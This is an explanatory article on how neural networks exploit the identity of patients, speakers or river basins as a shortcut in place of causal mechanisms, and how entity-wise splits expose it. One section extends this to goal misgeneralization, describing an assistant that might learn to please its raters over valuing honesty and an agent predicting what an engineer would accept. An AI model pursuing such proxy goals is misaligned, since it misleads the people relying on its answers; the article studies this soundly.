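# When Neural Networks Rely on Identity Instead of Causes, and What That Means for Learned Goals

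## What it means to rely on identity instead of causes

A neural network is a program that learns to predict from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the examples, and developers then check its accuracy on data they set aside. They can't tell from a high score alone what the network has learned. When the same patients or rivers appear many times in the data, a network can often do well by recognising each one and repeating the answer that went with it before. It may learn next to nothing about why the patient is ill or why the river rises. Medical researchers call this identity confounding. It matters when someone wants to use the network on a patient or river that wasn't in the data. It also raises a question about AI systems that pursue goals, since they learn those goals in training too.

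Developers of recent models report accuracies above 90% for detecting depression from voice recordings. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, tested how much of this performance depends on the speaker's identity. They cut recordings of clinical interviews with 189 people into short segments and trained the same kind of model twice, on the same amount of speech each time. The first model's training data included other segments from the people in the test, and it classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly. The second model was trained without any speech from those people, and its accuracy on the same test segments was 58.74%. The researchers could also use the first model to identify which of the 38 test speakers a segment came from, with 90.95% accuracy, compared with 2.63% by chance. The first model had apparently learned which diagnosis went with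 each speaker's voice, and little that applied to new speakers.

Identity predicts the diagnosis so well here because each person has only one label. Little (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Causal Analyses or Interventional Trials Are Required*, a commentary on Parkinson's disease, observes that many diseases of interest are chronic. A dataset may therefore contain several recordings of a person, all made while that person was ill or all made while they were well, so knowing who is speaking is enough to know the diagnosis.

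Each speaker in this example is an **entity**, an individual thing that recurs in a dataset. *Entity Aware Modelling* (Ghosh, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of prediction methods, uses the word for patients, river basins and users of online shops. It also fits proteins and places. An **identifier** is any model input that indicates which entity the data describe, such as a name, an ID number or a pair of coordinates.

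The depression model did not need a name or number for its speakers because their voices identified them. The voice served as an **identity proxy**, an input that nobody meant as an identifier but that singles out the entity anyway. Because of such proxies, deleting names from a dataset does not remove the information that identifies the entities in it. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), a study of voice and finger-tapping data, reports that the source of the confounding can be a biological signal or an artefact of the surroundings. Ordinary descriptive data can also be a source. Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025) point out in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* that a river model might use the exact combination of a basin's soil, terrain and vegetation values as a unique tag.

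The **mechanism** is the causal relation that produces the outcome and would still hold for an entity never seen before. For a river, it is the process by which rain passes through soil and vegetation and becomes flow. In diagnosing depression from speech, the illness affects the voice, so the model has to infer the cause from its effect. To do this, it needs to learn how depression changes the way people speak, if depression causes any change that a microphone can pick up.

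Identity is one kind of **shortcut**, a feature that predicts well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Other shortcuts don't involve individuals. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings for Alzheimer's research, using only the silent portions. Differences in room noise or equipment between patients and healthy volunteers could produce this result without the model recognising anyone.

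Reliance on identity also comes in degrees. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, tested models that detect Parkinson's disease from the voices of 32 people. They scored the models on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of ill above healthy. The score fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when they tested on people absent from training. They also changed how they weighted the ill and healthy groups, so identity may not account for the whole drop. The lower score was still well above guessing, so the models had probably learned some signs of disease as well as the speakers' identities.

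### Storing an answer and storing a rule

A model can store an answer about an individual, such as that a particular patient is ill. It can also store a rule about an individual, such as how a particular river responds to rain. The model has to apply that rule to rainfall data to make a prediction, whereas it can use a stored answer directly.

Ghosh and colleagues write a prediction as *y* = *p*(*x*, *z*), where *x* stands for the outside drivers, such as rain, and *z* for the entity's own characteristics, such as soil and land cover. The function *p* is the same for every entity. Two basins can receive the same rain and have very different flows, so a model given *x* but no information about *z* cannot predict both correctly.

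A model that has stored an answer predicts a fixed value for each entity and uses the input only to identify which entity is present. A model that has stored a rule computes *y* = *p*(*x*, *v*), where *v* is a set of numbers learned for one entity from that entity's history. Its prediction still varies with the rain, but *v* takes the place of the measured characteristics *z*, and no one can obtain *v* by examining the soil.

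Stored rules are often useful. In *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information*, Shalev, El-Yaniv and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 528 US river basins and let it learn 20 numbers for each. They scored its daily flow predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average. The median basin scored 0.73, the same as with a network that received 27 measured attributes per basin. With a network that had neither, the median was 0.59. The test covered years of weather the network had not seen in training, so it could not have achieved this result by giving a fixed answer for each river. The method also helps in regions without good maps of soil and vegetation.

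Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be applied to a river with no flow records, because its 20 numbers are learned from those records. Measured attributes can still be used for such a river. The same problem arises when a known entity changes. If loggers clear half the forest in a basin, the learned numbers still describe the basin as it was before.

A stored rule is a problem only when the model must handle new or changed entities. A hospital that follows the same patients for years may want a model that has learned how each of them responds to a drug, but that knowledge is not useful for screening the general public. A stored answer is more fragile because it becomes wrong even for a familiar patient as soon as that patient recovers.

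Designers have some control over how much a network relies on identity. *ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends AI models for a given task and learns a vector, a list of numbers, for every model and dataset it encounters. During training, the system randomly replaces these vectors with a shared placeholder, which forces it to learn from names and descriptions as well. Designers can also leave identity out altogether. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses GraIL, a program that reasons over networks of linked facts using only the pattern of links around the items in question. It learns no vector for any item, and it works on items and even whole networks that were absent from training.

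A model given good descriptions may still use them only as identifiers. The "entity-aware" river model in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning* (2019) takes in measured attributes of each watershed so that one network can learn how watersheds differ in their response to rain. The network could use those attributes to learn a general relation between soil and flow, or it could use them to recognize each watershed and apply a rule memorized for it. Both methods may be equally accurate on rivers it was trained on.

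### How to tell identity from mechanism

How developers divide their data determines whether a test can show that a model relies on identity instead of causes. A **random split** assigns individual records to training or test data at random, so the same entities occur in both. In an **entity-wise split**, no entity appears in both. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) calls these record-wise and subject-wise splits, and cites a review in which 28 of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis had split by record. Under a random split, a model can score perfectly by recalling the answer it stored for each entity. Training doesn't favor the mechanism when identity fits the examples just as well.

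An entity-wise split shows whether performance carries over to new entities, but it doesn't directly show what the model responds to. To learn that, researchers can alter the input in two complementary ways.

An **identity swap** tests whether the output stays the same when the identifier changes but the mechanism does not. A **mechanism change** tests whether the output changes as it should when the causes change but the identity stays recognisable. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formula that expresses the logic of the swap. In it, *u* is the causal feature, such as the shape and position of an object that a robot must pick up, and *v* is the shortcut, such as the background texture. An ideal robot chooses its action *a* so that *P*(*a* | *u*, *v*) = *P*(*a* | *u*), so changing *v* makes no difference for a given *u*. If *v* is the identity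 instead, the formula describes a model that passes the identity swap.

Satisfying the formula is only half of the requirement, because a model that gives the same output for every input also satisfies it. Such a model can be detected by changing the mechanism.

| What the model relies on | Identity swap | Mechanism change |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism | Output stays the same | Output changes as the causes dictate |
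| A stored answer | Output moves to the other entity's answer | Output stays the same |
| A stored rule | Output moves to what the other entity's rule gives | Output follows new rain but misses a change in the basin itself |
| Nothing (constant output) | Output stays the same | Output stays the same |

Real models often mix these, and then the size of each shift matters more than a pass or a fail.

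Either test can be hard to run cleanly. For voices, the obvious way to swap identity is to disguise the speaker, and *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech* (2026) examines detection on disguised voices. One of its anonymisers transcribes speech and has a synthetic voice read the transcript. This removes the speaker's identity, but it must also remove any tremor or hoarseness, so a drop in accuracy could come from either loss. Text is easier because an experimenter can replace a name and leave everything else unchanged.

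River-flow prediction is well suited to the mechanism change. Heudorfer and colleagues halved the forest-cover value for 63 basins, lowered two related vegetation values, and checked whether the predicted flow rose, as field experiments lead hydrologists to expect. The predicted flow rose on average but fell in many individual basins.

A prediction that changes when the identity is swapped indicates a failure only if the input contains the causes that matter. If a model has a basin's name and the rainfall but no soil data, the name stands in for real differences between basins, so swapping it should change the prediction.

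Researchers can also look at the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A **probe** is a simple model trained to read a given piece of information from these activations, such as who is speaking. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network's output may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers use an **activation intervention**, in which they change the activations and observe what happens to the output.

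*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model reads two pairs, each linking an entity to an attribute, and then has to give the attribute of one of the entities. The researchers suspected that the model tags the pairs internally as first and second. They averaged its activations over many questions about the first entity and did the same for the second, then subtracted one average from the model's activations and added the other. If the answer flips to the other entity's attribute, the model uses the tag to find its answer. A flip doesn't count against the model, because using the tag is correct behaviour in this task.

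### The same question about goals

Developers also train systems to act, and this training shapes what the systems pursue. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns reward becomes more frequent. For language models, the reward often comes from a **reward model**, a separate network trained on human preferences to score the language model's outputs.

A **proxy goal** leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. If every label in the training data is right, the agent may learn to predict either correctness or what the human engineer would say. Both goals produce perfect scores in training, but they lead to different predictions on code written to fool the engineer.

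**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. The definition requires competence because an agent that acts incompetently in a new setting has not shown that it is pursuing any goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, treat misgeneralization as part of the wider problem of predicting from an agent's training history what it will pursue in unfamiliar settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the objective that developers supply poorly represents what they want. The report's example of misgeneralization is an agent that learned to go to the place where a coin had always been, instead of to the coin.

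If a predictor can rely on identity instead of causes, a trained system's goals might too. An assistant rewarded for honest answers might learn to value honesty, or it might learn to please the people who rated it. Its behaviour would look the same as long as those people reward honesty. Roughly the same two tests apply to goals. The first changes who is asking and keeps the merits of the request fixed, and the second changes the merits and keeps the person.

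The inference is harder for goals than for diagnoses, though, because the diagnosis for each record is right or wrong, while observers have to work out a goal from behaviour that many goals could fit. Identity can also be a legitimate part of a goal. An assistant that manages one person's bank account should treat that person's instructions differently from a stranger's, so if swapping the identities changed its response, that would be a sign that it was working properly.

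## Why training can favour identity and ordinary testing can miss it

Training changes a network in whatever direction lowers its error on the training examples. If recognising the entity already brings that error to zero, learning the mechanism can't lower it further.

### The information argument

Information theory makes this exact. Let *Y* be the label, such as ill or healthy, *E* the entity, and *X* the causal features, such as the effects of a disease on the voice. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures uncertainty about the label in bits. It is 1 bit when half of the records come from ill people, and 0 when all records have the same label. *H*(*Y*|*E*) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the entity. The information that the causal features can still add is

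*I*(*Y*;*X*|*E*) = *H*(*Y*|*E*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*,*E*).

If each entity has only one label, knowing the entity determines the label, so *H*(*Y*|*E*) = 0. Knowing *X* as well can't increase the uncertainty, and entropy can't be negative, so *H*(*Y*|*X*,*E*) = 0 too. Their difference, *I*(*Y*;*X*|*E*), is therefore zero.

This can affect a network only if the input reveals *E*, as a voice reveals its speaker. A network that can tell the speakers apart and has stored a label for each makes no errors in training, so learning the signs of disease would not improve its training performance. The network won't necessarily learn this solution. If the signs of disease were also perfectly reliable, a network could avoid training errors by learning them instead, so training would permit either solution.

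Many outcomes vary within an entity. A river's flow *Y* changes from day to day, so a network that relies on identity has to store a rule *f*<sub>E</sub>(*x*) for each basin *E*, where *x* is the rainfall. Once the basin is known, rainfall still adds information about flow. The basin's characteristics *z*, such as soil and forest cover, add none as long as they stay fixed, because *E* determines *z* and so *I*(*Y*;*z*|*x*,*E*) = 0. Learning how soil affects flow therefore would not improve the network's predictions for these basins.

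In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models trained by rewarding correct final answers. They assume that, during training, the causal feature adds no information about the reward beyond what the shortcut provides. When each entity has only one label, this follows from the labels and doesn't have to be assumed. They also assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn, and conclude that training then favours networks that represent the shortcut and leave out the mechanism.

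Their argument also suggests why more data of the same kind may not help. They derive a lower bound on such a network's error under new conditions, (1 − η)δ, where η is the share of cases in which the shortcut still works and δ is the lowest average error in the other cases. This bound does not include the size of the training set. If a network diagnoses patients by recognising their voices, recording the same patients ten times as often would not help it diagnose someone new.

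Chen and colleagues tested models on 472 mathematics problems after changing a basic rule in the prompt, for example by stating that addition comes before multiplication. After training that rewarded correct final answers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, solved 79.24% of the ordinary problems and 43.64% of the changed ones. After training that rewarded each correct step, it solved 81.06% of the ordinary problems and 73.35% of the changed ones. The model had learned the ordinary rules before either kind of training, so the experiment shows that rewarding answers left an existing shortcut in place, but not that such rewards create one.

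### A clinic with 100 patients

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, half of them ill, and 100 recordings of each. One model recognises every speaker and outputs the diagnosis it stored for that person. Another uses a real sign of disease, regardless of who is speaking, and that sign gives the right answer 80% of the time.

The developers set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 recordings at random for testing, about 20 from each patient. The recognition model has stored a diagnosis for every patient in this test set, so it scores 100%, while the disease-signal model scores 80%. The clinic then uses both models on new patients, half of whom are ill. The recognition model has no stored diagnosis for them and can only guess, so its expected score is 50%. The disease-signal model still scores 80%, so the ordinary test ranked the two models in the wrong order for new patients.

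A test set can also mix familiar and new patients, for instance when someone has registered at two hospitals under different numbers. If a share *q* of the test records comes from known entities, the expected accuracy is

*A* = *q* · *A*<sub>known</sub> + (1 − *q*) · *A*<sub>new</sub>.

For the recognition model this is 0.5 + 0.5*q*.

| Share of test records from known patients | Recognition model | Disease-signal model |
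|---|---|---|
| 100% (random split) | 100% | 80% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 65% | 80% |
| 0% (entity-wise split) | 50% | 80% |

The test ranks the models correctly only if more than 40% of its records come from new patients. Developers who know *q* and the accuracy on known patients can solve the formula for *A*<sub>new</sub>. For example, if 80% of the records come from known patients and the model gets all of those right, an overall score of 90% means it is right on only half of the remaining records, which is no better than guessing.

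Even an entity-wise split can mislead when it contains few people. The recognition model will probably match a new voice to the most similar one it has stored and give that person's diagnosis for most of the new patient's recordings, so it tends to get most of a patient's recordings right or most of them wrong. With 20 new patients, its score varies roughly like the share of heads in 20 coin tosses, which exceeds 60% about one time in eight. Adding more recordings of the same 20 people would not make the estimate much more reliable.

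### Which feature a network learns

When several features predict the label, the network's choice depends partly on how easily it can extract each one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this **availability**, as distinct from how well a feature predicts. In one test, they generated data in which a core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut 85% of the time, but made the shortcut more available by making its effect on the input 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models had little of this bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and deeper networks had more of it.

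The same team made images of a circle and a square, with one feature encoded in each shape's colour. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the worse predictor. Identity often has a similar advantage, because a speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, while a tremor may be audible only in a few vowels.

Another influence is **simplicity bias**, the tendency of training to find simple functions. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a 2020 paper in which Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on simple features over complex ones even when the simple ones predicted less well. It reports a similar pattern for images of textures, where networks learned from a few coarse components although the many fine ones had greater predictive power. It is unclear whether this bias favours identity, because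 a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image is simple to learn, while a list of 100 voices and their diagnoses is complex.

Once a network has learned one feature, training may do little to teach it another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect **gradient starvation**. The paper describes an experiment that trained a standard network to distinguish brightened pictures of dogs from darkened pictures of cats. Tests on unaltered pictures showed that the network had learned to use brightness alone.

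*Gradient Starvation* (2020) worked out the mechanism for cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. Each example changes the network in proportion to the error that remains on it. With two classes, this error factor is 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>), where *m* is the network's score in favour of the correct class. The factor is 0.5 when the network favours neither class (*m* = 0) and about 0.007 when *m* = 5. If a network quickly learns to classify a patient's recordings by voice, those recordings will hardly change it further, even if they also contain clear signs of disease.

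The paper proves that strengthening the stronger of two features can weaken the trained network's response to the other. In symbols, d*z*<sub>2</sub>\*/d(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>) < 0, where *s*<sub>1</sub> is the strength of the first feature and *z*<sub>2</sub>\* is the final response to the second. The proof applies to two-class problems and very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. As a remedy, the paper proposes penalizing large outputs, which stops the network from becoming so confident.

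That penalty may not be enough. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved that linear networks learn features faster when most samples share them, and that these features keep more influence after training. This preference can persist even with the penalty. It would favour recognising a scanner that produced most of the images of ill patients. It should work against recognising individuals in the clinic, because each voice occurs in only 1% of the recordings, while a sign of disease may be common to all 50 ill patients.

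The training procedure also affects which feature a network relies on. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits, and the networks learned colour before shape. Training on smaller random batches of examples reduced their reliance on colour, while adding noise to the images increased it. Assuming the network has separate parts for the two features, the paper's theory also predicts that small batches favour the core feature, defined as one that always predicts the correct label. But when each patient has only one label, the speaker's identity also always predicts the correct label in training, so smaller batches may not help much.

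### The number of entities and the records of each

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed part, the *L* bits needed to specify the model, and a part that grows with the number of examples *n*, because each label needs *g* extra bits on average to correct for the model's imperfect predictions. The total is *L* + *n* · *g*. A complex model A becomes the better choice than a simple model B when

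*n* > (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>) / (*g*<sub>B</sub> − *g*<sub>A</sub>).

The test used images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark. The watermark came from a set of patterns that depended on the image's source. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise these patterns, much as it might learn to recognise hospitals from marks on their scans.

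When colour was the competing clue, networks relied on it when data were scarce and switched to the digit's shape as the data grew. When the watermark was the competing clue, they relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the watermark as the data grew further. This second switch came later when there were more patterns to memorise. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data can therefore make a network rely either more or less on the mechanism.

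The same accounting shows how the number of recordings per patient matters in the clinic. A sign of disease that is right 80% of the time leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per recording. Recognising a patient instead takes 1 bit to store the diagnosis and, say, 20 bits to describe the voice well enough to recognise it, however many recordings there are. Ignoring the bits needed once to describe the disease, recognition gives the shorter description when there are more than 21/0.72, or about 29, recordings per patient. The 20 bits are an invented figure, but any fixed number of bits per patient would produce a threshold.

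Researchers have studied a similar choice in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer trained on a limited set of tasks can store those tasks and recognise which one it is facing, or it can learn a general method for working out any task from the examples it is given. Raventós and colleagues showed in 2023 that the outcome depends on the number of training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes their result as follows: transformers trained on fewer than a critical number of tasks behaved as if they had stored them, while those trained on more behaved as if they used a general statistical method. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this transition does not depend on which tasks the test contains.

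Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data each solution needs. Each of their artificial documents has one of *D* topics, which play the role of entities. A topic is a set of probabilities for the *K* words in the vocabulary. A network can learn the *D* topics and identify which one a document has. Alternatively, it can count the words so far and predict each word with probability (*C* + 1)/(*t* + *K*), where *C* is how often that word has occurred among the first *t* words. The counting rule works equally well on topics absent from training.

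With *N* training documents of *T* words each, the stored topics still cause an average excess error of about *D*(*K* − 1)/(2*NT*). For this error to be small, the total number of words *NT* must be well above *DK*, so each topic needs many more training words than there are words in the vocabulary. The counting rule becomes available at about *N* = *K*<sup>2</sup>/(2*TG*) documents, where *G* is its average advantage over giving all words equal probability. This threshold does not depend on the number of topics. With many topics, a network should therefore learn the counting rule first. As it later learns the individual topics, its predictions on unseen topics should get worse.

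Small transformers behaved as the theory predicts. With 64 words and 32 topics, a transformer did worse on new topics than it would have by giving every word the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it followed the counting rule on both familiar and new topics. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a growing dataset will always end the general phase unless something limits the network's size or training.

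*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes such a limit. Its transformers predicted sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can recognise a chain from a shorter sequence than it needs to estimate the chain's probabilities afresh, but recognition requires storing every chain. With few chains, the network memorised them. With more, it first learned the general method of estimating probabilities and later replaced it with memorised chains. Above a second threshold in the number of chains, it appeared to keep the general method indefinitely. The paper attributes this to the network being unable to store and retrieve so many chains reliably.

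These were one-layer and two-layer networks on artificial data, so we can't use them to estimate how many patients a medical dataset needs. But they suggest that, for a fixed total number of records, it is better to have more entities with fewer records each.

### Equal scores, different models

Suppose another model for the clinic recognises familiar patients but uses the sign of disease for unfamiliar voices. It scores 100% on the random split, the same as the pure recognition model, so the ordinary test can't distinguish the two. On new patients, it scores 80%, while the pure recognition model scores 50%. When models with similar test scores behave differently on other data, the situation is called **underspecification**. D'Amour and colleagues brought it to wide attention in a 2022 paper.

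Models can differ in this way even when developers use the same data and code, because training starts from random numbers. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collected results from medical imaging studies that repeated training with different random starts. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points. In simulations that assumed a standard deviation of 1 point, a 1-point lead of one method over another was likely to be a false result regardless of test set size.

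The underlying studies had test sets of fewer than 200 cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation with larger ones. Their figures are for ordinary test scores, which would be identical for the two perfect models of the clinic. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), which deals with prostate cancer, points to a growing need for stress tests that measure more than a model's overall performance. An entity-wise split is a simple stress test for reliance on identity, and it can reveal a large drop in performance, as it did for the depression recordings.

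### Networks with a stored vector for each entity

Networks that learn separate numbers for every entity, like the river model with 20 per basin, can't handle an entity absent from training. *Exactness at Inference* illustrates this with family relations. TransE, a program that learns from networks of facts, gives each person and each relation a vector. If Alice is Bob's parent and Bob is Charlie's, training adjusts the vectors until Alice + parent ≈ Bob and Bob + parent ≈ Charlie. Adding the parent vector to Alice's vector twice then gives roughly Charlie's, so the program can also fit a vector for the grandparent relation.

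The rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent holds for any family. But if David, Eve and Frank were not in the training data, training never adjusted their vectors, and adding the grandparent vector to David's gives a meaningless result. Training on more facts about Alice's family would not change this. A network that takes raw recordings as input has no separate vector for each speaker, so it will give a definite answer even for a new voice, and a user may not notice that the answer is a guess.

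Designers can avoid the problem by keeping identity away from the part of the network that learns the rule. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) does this with a two-column memory. One column holds what each object looks like, and the other holds an abstract key for it. The part that learns rules works only with the keys and with measures of how well the stored items match. It can learn a rule such as "the first and third objects are the same" without information about what the objects are, and it applies such rules almost perfectly to new objects. However, the tasks involved only relations among objects in a single problem and did not require chains of reasoning like the grandparent rule.

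Because the program GraIL uses only the pattern of links, it treats two families with the same pattern alike. But it uses a trained network rather than an exact rule to estimate how plausible a fact is, so its answers about new families can be wrong.

### When identity is a poor shortcut

Recognising entities helps a network little when there are many of them and few records of each. If the clinic had one recording from each of 10,000 patients, storing each diagnosis would take 1 bit and save only 0.72 bits. A random split would also be an entity-wise split, since no patient could appear in both the training and test sets. But patients might still share a hospital or a recording device, which a network could recognise instead.

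The argument also weakens when labels vary within an entity. If every patient were ill in half of their recordings and well in the other half, knowing the speaker would reveal nothing about the diagnosis. Smaller variation helps less. Suppose each patient's usual diagnosis applies to 90% of their recordings. The sign of disease then adds about 0.10 bits to what identity provides, compared with 0.28 bits when the speaker is unknown, so training somewhat favours using it. But it can't improve accuracy, because the usual diagnosis is more likely to be right whenever the two clues conflict.

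Identity may also be hard to read from the input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the shortcut is difficult to learn or the mechanism is fairly simple. When the recognition model in the clinic confuses two speakers, it gives the wrong person's diagnosis, which is still correct about half the time by chance. A model that identifies the speaker in 60% of recordings would therefore be right in those and in about half of the rest, or about 80% overall, which is no better than relying on the sign of disease.

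## Holding out whole patients, hospitals and places

Researchers can measure how much a model gains from familiar entities by training the same kind of model under a random split and an entity-wise split and comparing the scores. Yeh and colleagues did this for depression, and others have done it with brain recordings, medical images and maps. Some use the same design to test river models on new basins and binding models on new proteins. Most of these studies find a gap between the two scores, but its size varies widely, and recognizing familiar entities isn't the only possible cause.

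### New patients

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, made an early comparison of random and entity-wise splits, using motion data from smartphones. Thirty people had carried a phone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs, which gave 10,299 short records. The researchers used **cross-validation**, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. With a random split (record-wise validation), the classifier got about 2% of activities wrong, even with data from only two people. With an entity-wise split (subject-wise validation), the error was 27% with two people and about 7% at best with thirty.

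Everyone in this dataset performed every activity, so the classifier couldn't succeed by storing one answer per person. But it could store a rule for how each person walks or climbs stairs. When trained on more people, it recognised strangers' activities more accurately. Record-wise validation didn't show this improvement because its error was already close to zero.

To find out which estimate is closer to the truth, the same team simulated patients. The value of each feature in a record was

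*y* = *a*β + *bu* + *cv* + *d*ε,

where β is 1 for ill people and −1 for healthy ones, *u* is a random number that stays fixed for each person, *v* changes from record to record, and ε is a small term common to the whole population. The weight *b* therefore controls how much people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease. The researchers tested every classifier again on ten simulated people who had played no part in the validation. Subject-wise validation came close to the true error, and record-wise validation greatly underestimated it, especially when there were few people. In the smallest datasets, raising *b* made the subject-wise error climb steeply but left the record-wise error low, because the classifier had already seen everyone's value of *u*.

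Much of the later evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut a recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds to give the network enough examples to learn from. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, reused two published network designs. They trained one to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no measurable impairment, and the other to find seizures in recordings of 14 people with epilepsy. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, made the comparison for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in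 EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, made it for schizophrenia on three public datasets. Guessing would score about 50% in every row below.

| Task | Random split | Entity-wise split |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (Brookshire and colleagues) | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Epileptic seizures (Brookshire and colleagues) | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| ADHD (Aggul) | 95.6% | 61.0% |
| Parkinson's disease (Aggul) | 92.0% | 56.2% |
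| Schizophrenia, Moscow data (Racz and Csukly) | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Schizophrenia, Warsaw data (Racz and Csukly) | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| Schizophrenia, Budapest data (Racz and Csukly) | 88.8% | 59.4% |

The seizure network lost 14 points and the Alzheimer's network almost 47. Brookshire and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, because each person with epilepsy contributed segments both with and without seizures.

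The schizophrenia scores in the table come from REVE, a large network pretrained on a vast and varied collection of EEG recordings. It lost 13 to 29 points, even though such training might be expected to teach it general features of brain activity and make it depend less on individuals. An older image network lost only 4 points on the Moscow data, a drop small enough to be due to chance, so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as on the patients.

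Recognising people may not explain the whole gap in Aggul's figures. Neighbouring segments overlapped by half, so a random split often put a near-duplicate of a test segment into the training data. Some models also do better on unseen children than those figures suggest. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, a 2026 study of the same 121 children, reports that methods with hand-built features lost more than 24 points, while a compact network still classified unseen children with 72.7% accuracy.

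Voice recordings show a similar range. When Datta and Miranda Soberanis changed only how the records were grouped, their score for detecting Parkinson's disease fell from 0.892 to 0.693, a larger drop than in their main comparison. They also tried to predict disease severity in 42 patients with about 140 recordings each. Under a random split, the model did slightly better than predicting the average severity for everyone. For new patients it did no better than that, and it relied mostly on age, which differs between patients but hardly changes across one patient's recordings.

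### How common the error still is

In the literature review by Saeb and colleagues, papers that wrongly split their data by record reported a median error of 5.6%, while papers that split by subject reported 13.0%. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often.

Recent reviews found very different results across fields. Racz and Csukly screened 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEG and found that 41 had split the data by segment, while 13 were too vague to judge. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a 2026 review of 46 studies that used one public dementia dataset, placed 22 in its weakest group for validity, often because of how they split the data. In dentistry, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had split by patient.

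Studies in other fields seem to separate training and test patients more often. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 of 44 studies had clearly done so. Those studies reported accuracies of 66% to 90%, while studies with a high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure is based on only three studies. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies as low risk, based on their reported methods.

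Public datasets help to perpetuate the error. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined widely used collections of brain-tumour scans. One of their main sources contains 3,064 image slices from 233 patients, and every published split divides it by image. Of the 201 test images in one collection that the study could trace to this source, 95.5% had another slice from the same patient in the training data. A well-known malaria collection has 27,558 images of cells from about 200 patient slides. According to *MalariaNet* (2026), researchers still usually split it by cell, although every file name includes the slide's identifier. Sometimes it is impossible to split the images by patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses 1,224 public images from 230 patients, published without any record of which image belongs to which patient.

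Having the same patients in the training and test data doesn't always raise the score. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026) tested nine models on 217 doctors' notes, 18 of which came from patients who also had notes in the training data. Removing those 18 notes slightly improved the average scores. Even perfect recognition of these patients could have raised the scores only a little, because they accounted for so few of the test notes.

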